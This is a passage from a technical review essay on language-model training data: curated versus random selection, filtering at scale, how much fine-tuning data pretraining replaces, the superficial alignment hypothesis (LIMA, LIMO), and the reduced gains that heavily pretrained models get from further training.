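In the setting without a gap, one method led by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but that lead had disappeared by the end. The curated mixtures still produced different models. One lowered perplexity on Common Crawl web pages from 42.7 to 36.8 but raised it on code from 5.2 to 6.7. Averaged over the seven sources, the changes roughly cancelled out. In the second setting, Common Crawl was the target and absent from the pool, and every method did better than equal shares by giving more weight to text similar to it.

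The selection experiment is the better test because only the target changed. The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, either on a pool of five billion tokens of mathematical web pages or on the three billion tokens that each method selected from it. The targets were held-out text from the same web pages, with a Δ of 0.016, and a blend of two collections of mathematical problems with worked answers, with a Δ of 0.158. Accuracy is the average over eight tests, most of them in mathematics.

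| Training data | Accuracy, web-page target | Accuracy, problem target | Loss on web pages | Loss on problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Whole pool | 17.2 | 17.2 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Random selection | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| EL2N | 14.9 | 14.9 | 1.76 | 1.19 |
| RHO-1 | 14.5 | 27.1 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| BLADE | 17.5 | 31.3 | 1.73 | 0.45 |

EL2N keeps the examples with the largest prediction errors regardless of the target, so its accuracy is the same in both columns. RHO-1 instead favours tokens whose loss is high compared with that of a model of the target distribution, and BLADE adjusts its selection directly to lower the target loss. BLADE only matched the whole pool when the target was the web pages, but it gained 14.1 points from the same pool when the target was the problems. When the researchers blended the two targets in varying proportions,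 BLADE's gain rose steadily with Δ.

The losses in the table fit the simpler reading of Δ. Training on the whole pool lowered the loss on web pages by 0.27 and on problems by 0.12. The difference, 0.15, is close to the reported Δ.

### Short runs and a chosen target

The models in the mixture experiments had very little training. Each run took 40,000 steps, with eight sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 655 million tokens. That is four tokens per parameter, while the usual guideline is 20. A check with a 1.1-billion-parameter model used the same number of steps, or 0.6 tokens per parameter. Advancement is a claim about unlimited training, but these experiments can show only that a lead lasted to the end of a short run.

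A larger Δ does not always mean a larger gain, either. The small pool had the highest Δ, but the best mixture lowered the loss there by only 0.09, compared with 0.20 when the target was a missing source. At 1.1 billion parameters, the 0.20 reduction fell to 0.14, so some of the benefit may shrink as models grow.

The selection experiment depends on what counts as the target. All the accuracy figures come from the same eight tests, most of which are more like the problem collections than the web pages. A team that named the web pages as its target would have measured almost no gap and concluded that curation would help little, even though curating its existing pool could have raised accuracy by 14 points. A Δ near zero is informative only if the stated target is the one the team cares about.

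This also complicates how Wang and colleagues explain the strong performance of random samples in the experiment by Xia and colleagues. They attribute it to a near-zero gap, but they did not measure Δ for that pool. There may have been a gap that the selection methods could not correct because none of them had examples of the tests to guide selection. EL2N failed in this way when the gap was large. RDS+ did have such examples, and its success in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* favours this second explanation.

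The choice of base model is the most serious limit on what this evidence shows about saturation. Wang and colleagues chose TinyLlama over a highly optimised model so that saturated abilities would not hide the effect of selection. That is a sensible way to isolate the gap, but it leaves out the saturated models at issue here. They also tested continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which is much closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning on a few thousand answers. Jain and colleagues selected for a target in fine-tuning, but their training sets were too small to show whether the lead would have lasted.

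Δ could mislead on a saturated model. If the uncurated run barely changes the model, and the reference is the model before the run, both improvements are close to zero and so is Δ, even if the pool matches the target poorly. The reference must also not appear in the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens from the web.

### Hard examples or easy ones

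Some difficulty-based selection methods keep the hard examples, and others keep the easy ones. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, worked out when each choice is right. In their model, a classifier learns from examples that an imperfect labeller has marked. A separate judge estimates how far each example lies from the boundary between the two classes, and the closest examples are the hard ones. If the labeller's boundary is at an angle θ to the true one, a share θ/π of the labels is wrong, so an angle of 18 degrees means 10% wrong labels.

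Suppose the judge is accurate, data are plentiful, and the team has decided what share to keep. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labels are right, because those examples locate the boundary most precisely. But if the labeller is unreliable, keeping the easiest is best, because wrong labels are most common near the boundary.

This theorem compares ways of keeping the same share of the data, so it doesn't show whether discarding any data helps. Dohmatob and colleagues varied the share kept in four situations, with 100 or 5,000 examples and with good or poor labels, keeping the hard examples each time. Using all the data was best in every situation except the one with 5,000 examples and good labels, where a small set of hard examples did better. By the definitions above, even that gain is acceleration, because with correct labels and unlimited examples the full set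 would lead this classifier to the true boundary, and no subset could do better.

An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, showed the same switch. The researchers trained an image classifier, used it to label and rank pictures, and trained on the pictures they kept. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling classifier had learned from 160,000 pictures, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from all 1.2 million.

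Dohmatob and colleagues are less convincing when they apply their theory to language models. They cite a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the two scores differ by one question. In another study, scores on the hardest questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million, though not steadily, since 10,000 examples gave a higher score than 114,000. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by saying the base model is a strong generator of solutions for most questions and a weak one for the hardest. But in their theory the generator is whatever labels the training data, and they note elsewhere that a larger model wrote the solutions in such projects. The theory does not include the base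 model's strength, which is what pretraining changes.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a compatible experimental result for supervised fine-tuning. The study split datasets into three equal parts by difficulty and fine-tuned models on each. The best difficulty level depended on the amount of data used. A method that always prefers hard examples will therefore beat random sampling in some comparisons and fail to in others, even with the same base model.

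### Filtering when computation is plentiful

Filtering pretraining data is the most established form of curation, and it works at ordinary computing budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens and found that those trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than those trained on a uniform random sample. But strict filtering leaves little text, and *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, warns that heavily filtered datasets will become too small as computing budgets grow.

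In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked how filtering affects models when computation is no longer the constraint. They applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They then trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as was useful, and compared the lowest losses.

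At low training budgets, the raw sample was the worst choice. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the four less strictly filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the raw sample still did better when the researchers increased that version to 100 million.

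Deliberately adding junk data did surprisingly little harm. Random strings of letters harmed small models, but the damage shrank as models got larger. Web pages with their words in random order even helped a 330-million-parameter model eventually, unless they outnumbered normal pages by eight to one. The shuffled pages were added to the normal ones, so they still carried information about which words occur together.

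The filters' lead disappeared with more training, so in one respect this is acceleration on a large scale. But Mohri and colleagues measured loss on cleaned English text, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, and the English filter alone removed 72% of the raw sample, so the gap between training data and target was wide. On the simplest reading of the gap account, removing the mismatched text should have improved the final model, but the final model was worse.

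Two differences between the studies probably explain this. Wang and colleagues let the supply of examples grow without limit, so discarding some does no lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply and let computation grow, so every discarded page removed useful training data. The second difference is model capacity. In the perceptron model of mixtures, two sources label similar inputs by different rules, and a single boundary has to compromise between them. A large language model can usually distinguish a forum post from a textbook by context, and it can learn both. Mohri and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If the inputs of different tasks are fully separable, a model with enough capacity fits all the tasks without interference, while a smaller one has to fit some of them less well.

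Capacity does not help when the data give wrong answers to the very questions the model will face. Mohri and colleagues derived how much a filter helps in that case, on the assumption that a large model answers by weighing up similar training examples:

reduction in loss = −log(p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer, and r is the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. A filter that is half as likely to keep wrong text as right text (r = 0.5) lowers the loss by 0.01 when p = 0.98 and by 0.22 when p = 0.6. A filter that is twice as likely to keep wrong text (r = 2) would raise the loss by 0.34 when p = 0.6. In a brief check of Common Crawl pages on four academic subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so filtering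 them would help little. Filtering could help more with a fine-tuning set that has many wrong answers.

In practice, pretraining is far from the point where raw text outperforms filtered text. Larger samples need more passes to reach that point. For a model with one billion parameters, it took about one pass with a sample of 670 million tokens, three with two billion and ten with ten billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the 240 trillion tokens of an entire Common Crawl collection and estimate that raw text would overtake one common filter at around 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. This figure is very uncertain because the collection is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They did not study fine-tuning.

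### Adding a pretrained starting point

None of these theories can yet explain saturation caused by pretraining, because they don't include the model's pretraining history. In the perceptron mixture model of Wang and colleagues, the final state depends only on the data, whatever the starting weights, so longer pretraining could not change what curation ultimately achieves. To explain this kind of saturation, a theory has to start from pretrained weights, let them influence where fine-tuning ends, and treat the amount of pretraining as a variable.

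*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a regression task. Many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and training ends at the one nearest to the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model only in the directions that the fine-tuning examples cover, and the model keeps what it learned in pretraining in all other directions.

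The choice of data then matters even after training has converged, because it determines what the model overwrites. The best examples cover only the directions where the pretrained model falls short, so they are hard for that model in particular. Examples that also cover well-learned directions can replace good weights with worse ones, so a larger dataset can do harm. This favors carefully curating small fine-tuning sets, and the researchers found support for doing so in experiments with GPT-2 on the same regression task. But they assume unlimited pretraining data, so their theory cannot show how the value of curation changes as pretraining grows.

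*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) lets the amount of pretraining data vary in a very simple network that learns one task and then another, where the two tasks may share useful features. The broader question of how pretrained weights let fine-tuning work with less data is still poorly understood in theory, according to *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026).

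Pretraining could weaken acceleration by leaving a smaller shortfall for fine-tuning to remove, even if curated data stay as efficient as before. Suppose that a fixed budget of random examples removes half of a model's remaining shortfall on the target, and the same budget of curated examples removes 60%. A model that starts ten points short ends five points short with random data and four with curated data, so curation gains one point. If longer pretraining has already cut the shortfall to two points, the model ends 1.0 point short with random data and 0.8 with curated data, a gain of only 0.2 points. Whether real models behave this way depends on how much fine-tuning data pretraining replaces, which researchers have measured as effective data transferred.

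## Why pretraining can leave fine-tuning data little to add

If pretraining has already taught a model most of what a fine-tuning set contains, neither a curated sample nor a random one adds much. The clearest measurement of this effect dates from 2021. Later arguments are about how few examples a pretrained model needs and whether it matters which ones.

### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some language models only on code in the programming language Python, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a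 simple law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the law to the experiments. For models pretrained on text, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters and one million characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 1,100 and D_F^0.18 is about 12, so D_T is 19,000 × 12 × 1,100, or about 250 million characters. Pretraining on English is therefore equivalent to about 250 times as much Python as the fine-tuning set contains. With ten million characters of Python, D_T rises to about 380 million, so ten times as much fine-tuning data increases the total, D_F + D_T, by only 55%.

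The law can also be used to estimate roughly how much curation could help. Suppose careful selection makes each character of Python as useful as two random ones. That would double the effective data for a model without pretraining. For the pretrained model, starting from one million characters, it would raise the total effective data by about 14%. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, which is closer to Python. With that mix, k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, and the same doubling adds only 7%. Model size hardly affects these percentages. Under this law, curation loses value mainly because the pretraining data resemble the target.

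The fit is approximate. In one example, for a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, while the law's constants give 475 times. The law covers only one target and small fine-tuning sets, and it has no term for the length of pretraining, which the researchers did not vary. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a law that includes the amount of pretraining data. Under that law, as the amount grows without limit, the benefit of pretraining approaches a ceiling, and further improvement must come from other sources, such as more fine-tuning data.

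Hernandez and colleagues also found cases where pretraining did harm. When trained on more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with one million parameters reached a lower loss without pretraining than with it. The pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would normally bring a model of that size close to its best performance. The researchers called this ossification, because the weights seemed to have hardened and adapted less well to new data. They did little tuning of the training settings and warned that larger models might behave differently. Ossification is an unlikely explanation for the weak results of curation in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, which used far larger models and very little fine-tuning data. It is also a reduced ability to learn from new data, which does not show that the small models had little left to learn.

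### Where better pretraining stops helping

Even perfect performance in pretraining may leave a later task partly unsolved. To describe how accuracy on later tasks levelled off in their 4,800 image-recognition experiments, Abnar and colleagues fitted this curve to the best results:

e_later = k × (e_pre)^α + e_IR

Here e_pre is the error rate on the pretraining task and e_later is the error rate on the later one. The constants k and α are specific to this curve, and e_IR is the later error that would remain if the pretraining error fell to zero. With invented values of k = 0.8, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.1, cutting the pretraining error from 50% to 25% lowers the later error from 30% to 15%. Cutting it from 25% to zero lowers the later error only from 15% to 10%.

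Ambiguous images that nobody could label with confidence can't fully explain the remaining error, because e_IR changed with the choice of pretraining dataset and with the number of labelled images from the later task. The researchers found a better explanation by testing the network layer by layer. Most of the experiments kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The last layer's output worked best for tasks similar to pretraining, but the output of the fifth or sixth layer worked better for recognising types of bowel tissue under a microscope. Further pretraining had refined features that the tissue task did not need, and the network lacked the fine detail that the task required.

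The same mechanism explains why a model with worse pretraining accuracy sometimes did better on later tasks. The researchers raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, above its best value for pretraining in the final layer only. Pretraining accuracy fell, but accuracy on some later tasks rose. The stronger penalty pushed information out of the final layer, which is discarded for later tasks, and into the layers that are reused.

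Task data still has plenty to add after this kind of saturation. Adding labelled images from the later task generally lowered e_IR, which better pretraining could not do. A score that stays flat as pretraining improves is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing left to learn from fine-tuning.

### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, meaning training the model to behave as a helpful assistant, would then mostly teach it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of fine-tuning examples should be enough.

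LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another source.

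None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 such conversations, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argue that so few examples could not have taught the model to converse, and must have brought out an ability it already had.

That is a plausible reading of the chat results. But the evaluation relied on preferences between open-ended answers, and those preferences depend on fluency and format as well as correctness. It could not show whether, for instance, fine-tuning on many more examples would have improved the model's mathematics.

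### Style levels off before accuracy

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on questions with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 task-specific examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following, and questions that require combining facts. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a fitted constant. Each doubling of the data raised the score by a similar percentage, so each added example raised it less than the one before, but scores kept rising.

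The researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to find out what the models learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the set grew to thousands. One of the models was Llama-3-8B, which had been heavily pretrained, so fine-tuning data was still useful after heavy pretraining.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a version trained on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked to choose the better answer, as in the original study, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time. A preference test can therefore suggest that a thousand general examples are enough even when the model still gets most answers wrong.

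Two further results count against the strong form of the hypothesis. Larger models gained more from additional examples than smaller ones in the same family, although the researchers ran few experiments at 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning could also add knowledge. After training on 100 news events that occurred after its pretraining cutoff, the base model correctly answered 37% of the questions that required reasoning from those events, up from 12%. A version that had first been trained in this kind of reasoning reached 55%, up from 27%.

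### From chat to competition mathematics

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the hypothesis to difficult mathematics. They argue that newer models have seen enough mathematics in pretraining to need only a demonstration of how to use it. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical material, about twice as much as all of Llama 2's pretraining data. The model also needs room to write out long solutions, which earlier chat models rarely did.

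"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" selected 817 problems that strong models often failed to solve from a pool of tens of millions, and paired them with detailed solutions that include checks of the steps. It compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on this set with the same model fine-tuned on two much larger sets. The tests included AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 questions, and MATH500, a broader test with 500.

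| Model | Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO, 817 examples | 10.0 | 60.4 |

(A later version of LIMO uses 800 examples, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), so published scores vary.)

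The last row is the best evidence for the role of pretraining. The two Qwen models have the same architecture and size, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because both models had already been instruction-tuned, possibly in different ways, and the 817 examples added to an unknown amount of earlier fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues also did not compare their set with 817 random examples from the same pool.

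Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined which AIME questions such small sets help with in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They sorted the questions into four difficulty levels and fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on sets of different sizes. On medium questions, about 1,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from around 10% to 90%. Small sets helped much less on hard questions, where accuracy kept rising with more data before levelling off near 65%. The levels are partly circular, because the researchers defined them by how well models including LIMO had done, but that does not explain why more data kept helping on the hard questions.

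On other tasks, the plateau may come much later or not at all. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that scores on questions requiring both knowledge and reasoning were still rising at 500,000 training examples.

### The dispute in 2026

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that makes both sides' results comparable. They measure how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score:

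C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

A program here is a short script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or new weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to the model can reach a high score on many tasks that would otherwise be complex.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph) was enough for Olmo3-32B, an open model, to score 72.2% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Without any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs mostly supplied a prompt and left the weights unchanged. So little text could hardly teach a model arithmetic, which is strong evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability.

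Higher scores require much larger programs. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving on the same test until the programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accommodate the results of Raghavendra and colleagues by arguing that a small amount of information can be enough for a good score, while the best possible score may take far more. The revised hypothesis no longer implies that a few examples are enough to achieve everything fine-tuning can.

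Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the reported lengths are only upper bounds. Estimating how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model is also very hard, so the study cannot show how much of the necessary information pretraining supplied. As of 2026, the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining supplies much of the ability and fine-tuning brings it out with little added information, but contradicts the version in which fine-tuning only changes style.

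### How a larger fine-tuning set can do worse

Fine-tuning on NuminaMath's 100,000 examples left Qwen2.5 worse than before, whereas diminishing returns would only explain why adding examples stops helping. Javanmard and colleagues (ICML 2026) explain how this could happen in the simplified transformer described earlier, which keeps its pretrained weights in every direction that the fine-tuning examples do not cover.

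The model infers a linear rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. Each direction in the inputs has a variance, which measures how strongly it features in the data. Call this variance σ₀ in pretraining, a in fine-tuning and σ in the final test. With unlimited examples and long prompts, the coefficient that the model uses for an independent direction approaches

η/a if a > 0, or 1/σ₀ if a = 0

where η is a constant set by the step size of the worked solutions. The ideal coefficient is 1/σ. If pretraining covered a direction well, σ₀ already matches σ, and the direction needs no fine-tuning. If pretraining neglected it, hard examples with a = ησ correct the error.

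The danger comes from examples that only weakly cover something the model already knew. If a is a tenth of ησ, the coefficient ends up ten times too large. More examples of the same kind do not fix this, because they make the model fit the wrong coefficient more exactly.

Javanmard and colleagues simulated this with 400 directions, half of them underrepresented in pretraining. As they added examples, the error fell at first and then rose. When the fine-tuning data strongly interfered with pretraining, the error stayed above its lowest point even with very large fine-tuning sets. However, part of the rise was a sharp peak where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of directions the data covered, and regressions often have such a peak even without pretraining. The theory also assumes that training runs until it converges, which takes longest in the faintly covered directions.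 Stopping early, as developers usually do, should prevent some of the damage.

Their GPT-2 experiments showed the same fall and rise, but the network had only 9.5 million parameters and the task involved no language. As evidence from actual language models, the researchers cite *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), which they say found that larger fine-tuning sets erase the benefits of good pretraining data. But the power laws of Raghavendra and colleagues and the steady gains in *NaturalThoughts* show that size alone isn't harmful. In the theory, too, the harm depends on what the additional examples cover.

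### Why any few examples will not do

A small fine-tuning set can be enough, but that doesn't mean most small sets would work. Several of the studies most often cited as evidence that fine-tuning needs little data also found that the choice of data mattered a great deal.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with and without filters for quality and style. The model trained on the filtered set scored half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also gave better results than an equal number of uniform how-to articles, though the two sources differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered set sixteenfold brought no clear improvement, which suggests that returns to quantity had saturated in this experiment even though better data still helped.

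Ye and colleagues tested quality more directly by keeping the same 500 training problems and changing only the solutions. Training on the best-organised solutions, which explained their steps and checked them often, raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and 12 points on MATH500 compared with the worst. The MATH500 result is more reliable because that test has 500 questions, while AIME has 30. In a separate experiment, training on difficult problems instead of simple ones raised the AIME score by 16 points. The difficult problems came from past AIME papers, so part of that gain may reflect similarity to the test, although the same set also gave the best score on MATH500.

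Sun and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found only about a 1% difference between a carefully constructed set and a random one. With 30 test questions, they could easily have missed a difference of several points. But they drew their random examples from a pool of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written, after removing the wrong answers. Within that pool, the branch of mathematics hardly mattered. Results were worse with short solutions, with solutions by Google's Gemini to the same problems, or with fewer than 500 examples. The researchers made the important choice, the kind of solution, before they drew any sample. A random baseline can therefore be strong because it benefits from the work that went into building the pool.

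A good example is harder to define than these results suggest, because correctness and tidiness are imperfect guides to what a model will learn. The survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes work in which solutions reworded by a language model, even those with errors, led to better results than manually constructed ones. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding noise and irrelevant material to small reasoning sets improved performance.

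The best examples also depend on the model. According to Yu and colleagues, one study found that the ideal solution length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes the most useful problems as those a model solves only some of the time. Stronger pretraining changes which problems those are, so a small set chosen for one model may be too easy for its successor.

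Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the successful program but not the work of finding it. There are 2^4,358 possible strings of 4,358 bits, and almost all of them would do nothing useful. A pretrained model can therefore need very little additional information and still depend heavily on getting the right information, which curation is meant to provide.

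## Why heavily pretrained models gain less from further training

A model may gain little from new data even when the data contain plenty that it hasn't learned. Pretraining may have left its weights slow to adapt, or may not have produced features that the new task needs. Either problem would limit the benefit of curation, because the model would learn little even from better examples.

### A scaling law for reused models

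Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the benefit of further training depends on the amount of pretraining. They carried out more than 450 training runs with models of 15 million to one billion parameters. They pretrained each model on D₁ tokens of web pages, then trained it on another D₂ tokens in one of two ways. In continued pretraining, the second stage used code or mathematical text. In model growth, they enlarged the model, for example by stacking a copy of its layers on top of the originals, and went on training it on web pages. The loss on held-out text from the second stage followed this law:

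L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

E is again the loss that always remains, and the rest is the reducible loss. A and the three α's are positive constants fitted to the runs, and log is the natural logarithm. The factor D₁^(−α₁) is the head start from pretraining. The effective exponent, α₂ − α₃ log D₁, is the size of the power of D₂ and determines how quickly the second stage lowers the loss. It shrinks as D₁ grows, so each added token in the second stage helps a more heavily pretrained model less. If α₃ were zero, doubling D₂ would remove the same share of the reducible loss however long the model had been pretrained.

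With an effective exponent of 0.10, doubling D₂ multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.10), or 0.933, a cut of 6.7%. With an exponent of 0.06, the cut is 4.1%. Curation would give the same cuts if it made each token worth two random ones.

The fitted coefficients show how much pretraining changes the exponent in practice. The fits below include a separate term for model size, so the percentages apply only to the part of the loss that depends on tokens.

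| Second stage | α₂ | α₃ | Exponent after 1 billion pretraining tokens | Exponent after 100 billion | Cut from doubling D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 7.0%, falling to 6.7% |
| Growth by stacking | 0.119 | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 3.9%, falling to 2.9% |

For code, a hundredfold increase in pretraining barely changes the exponent. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.06 would take about 10^17 times as much pretraining. The size of this effect is uncertain because the published fit gives its coefficient, α₃, to only one significant digit, and a separate fit to a model with 100 million parameters gave 0.004 for code, four times the published value. Saturation is clearer when models are grown by stacking.

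The evidence that some interaction exists is stronger. Liew and Kato compared their law with the same formula without the α₃ interaction. They fitted each version to all the runs but one, then predicted the run left out. Including the interaction reduced the typical error by 25% for code and by 64% for stacking. The version with the interaction fit best in all eight settings, including one where a quarter of the second-stage data came from the original web pages.

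### A slower learner that starts ahead

A model with a lower exponent can still be the better model. If two models continue pretraining on code, one after a billion tokens of web pages and the other after 100 billion, the fitted α₁ of 0.048 implies that the second starts with 20% less token-dependent loss. After ten billion tokens of code, it still has 11% less, even though it has learned more slowly.

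Rearranging the law shows when the lead would disappear. The two factors that contain D₁ combine into

D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ log D₂)

so more pretraining lowers the final loss as long as log D₂ is below α₁/α₃. For code, that point lies beyond 10^20 tokens, far more text than exists. For stacking, where α₁ is 0.087, it lies at about four trillion tokens, but rounding in α₃ alone would allow anything from 60 billion to more than a quadrillion.

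Liew and Kato looked for this crossover and could not confirm it. They stacked models with 15 million parameters and trained them on up to 28 billion further tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the change of about 0.006 from repeating a run with another random seed. They also grew models from 0.5 to one billion parameters. The model with the most pretraining stayed ahead of the one with the least, but its lead in loss shrank, as the law predicts, from 0.008 after 148 billion further tokens to 0.004 after 258 billion.

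Saturation can still make an old model a poor choice for further training. A one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook the models grown from smaller ones. The relevant comparison for a developer is between the old model and a new one, each trained on the same number of new tokens.

These findings apply to second training stages of hundreds of millions to billions of tokens. Liew and Kato treat instruction tuning separately because it uses far less data and its scaling is harder to analyse. Extending the scaling law to 10,000 instruction examples, or to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, is therefore guesswork.

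### What might slow the learning

The clearest internal difference Liew and Kato found was in gradient size. When one-billion-parameter models began training on code, those with more pretraining generally had larger gradients. The researchers suggest that these models sit on a steep part of the loss surface for the new data, where progress is difficult. This would fit with progressive sensitivity, the finding that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining.

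Larger gradients could also be a symptom rather than a cause. The runs used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, and capped unusually large gradients, so a larger gradient did not automatically produce a larger step. Among the other measurements, neither weight size nor fluctuation in the training loss rose steadily with D₁, and a direct estimate of sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move, was only loosely related to D₁.

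Liew and Kato also built a toy model in which the exponent falls with the logarithm of D₁. Features sit on a tree with k branches at every fork. They become rarer with distance from the root at a rate λ, and the learning exponent is λ/log k. Liew and Kato then assume that pretraining uncovers more features and so widens the tree, multiplying k by a power of D₁. This lowers the exponent roughly in proportion to log D₁. The model reproduces the shape of the law, but the result depends mostly on the assumption about branching, and nobody has shown that pretraining affects real features in this way.

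The law does not distinguish a model that learns poorly from one that has only difficult material left, because both would remove a smaller share of the remaining loss with each doubling of the data. A better test would use material the model has never seen.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), from the AI company Zyphra, reports such a test on models with 5 to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on five billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. The main model therefore never learned any Vietnamese, and every copy had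 the same amount left to learn from Vietnamese text itself.

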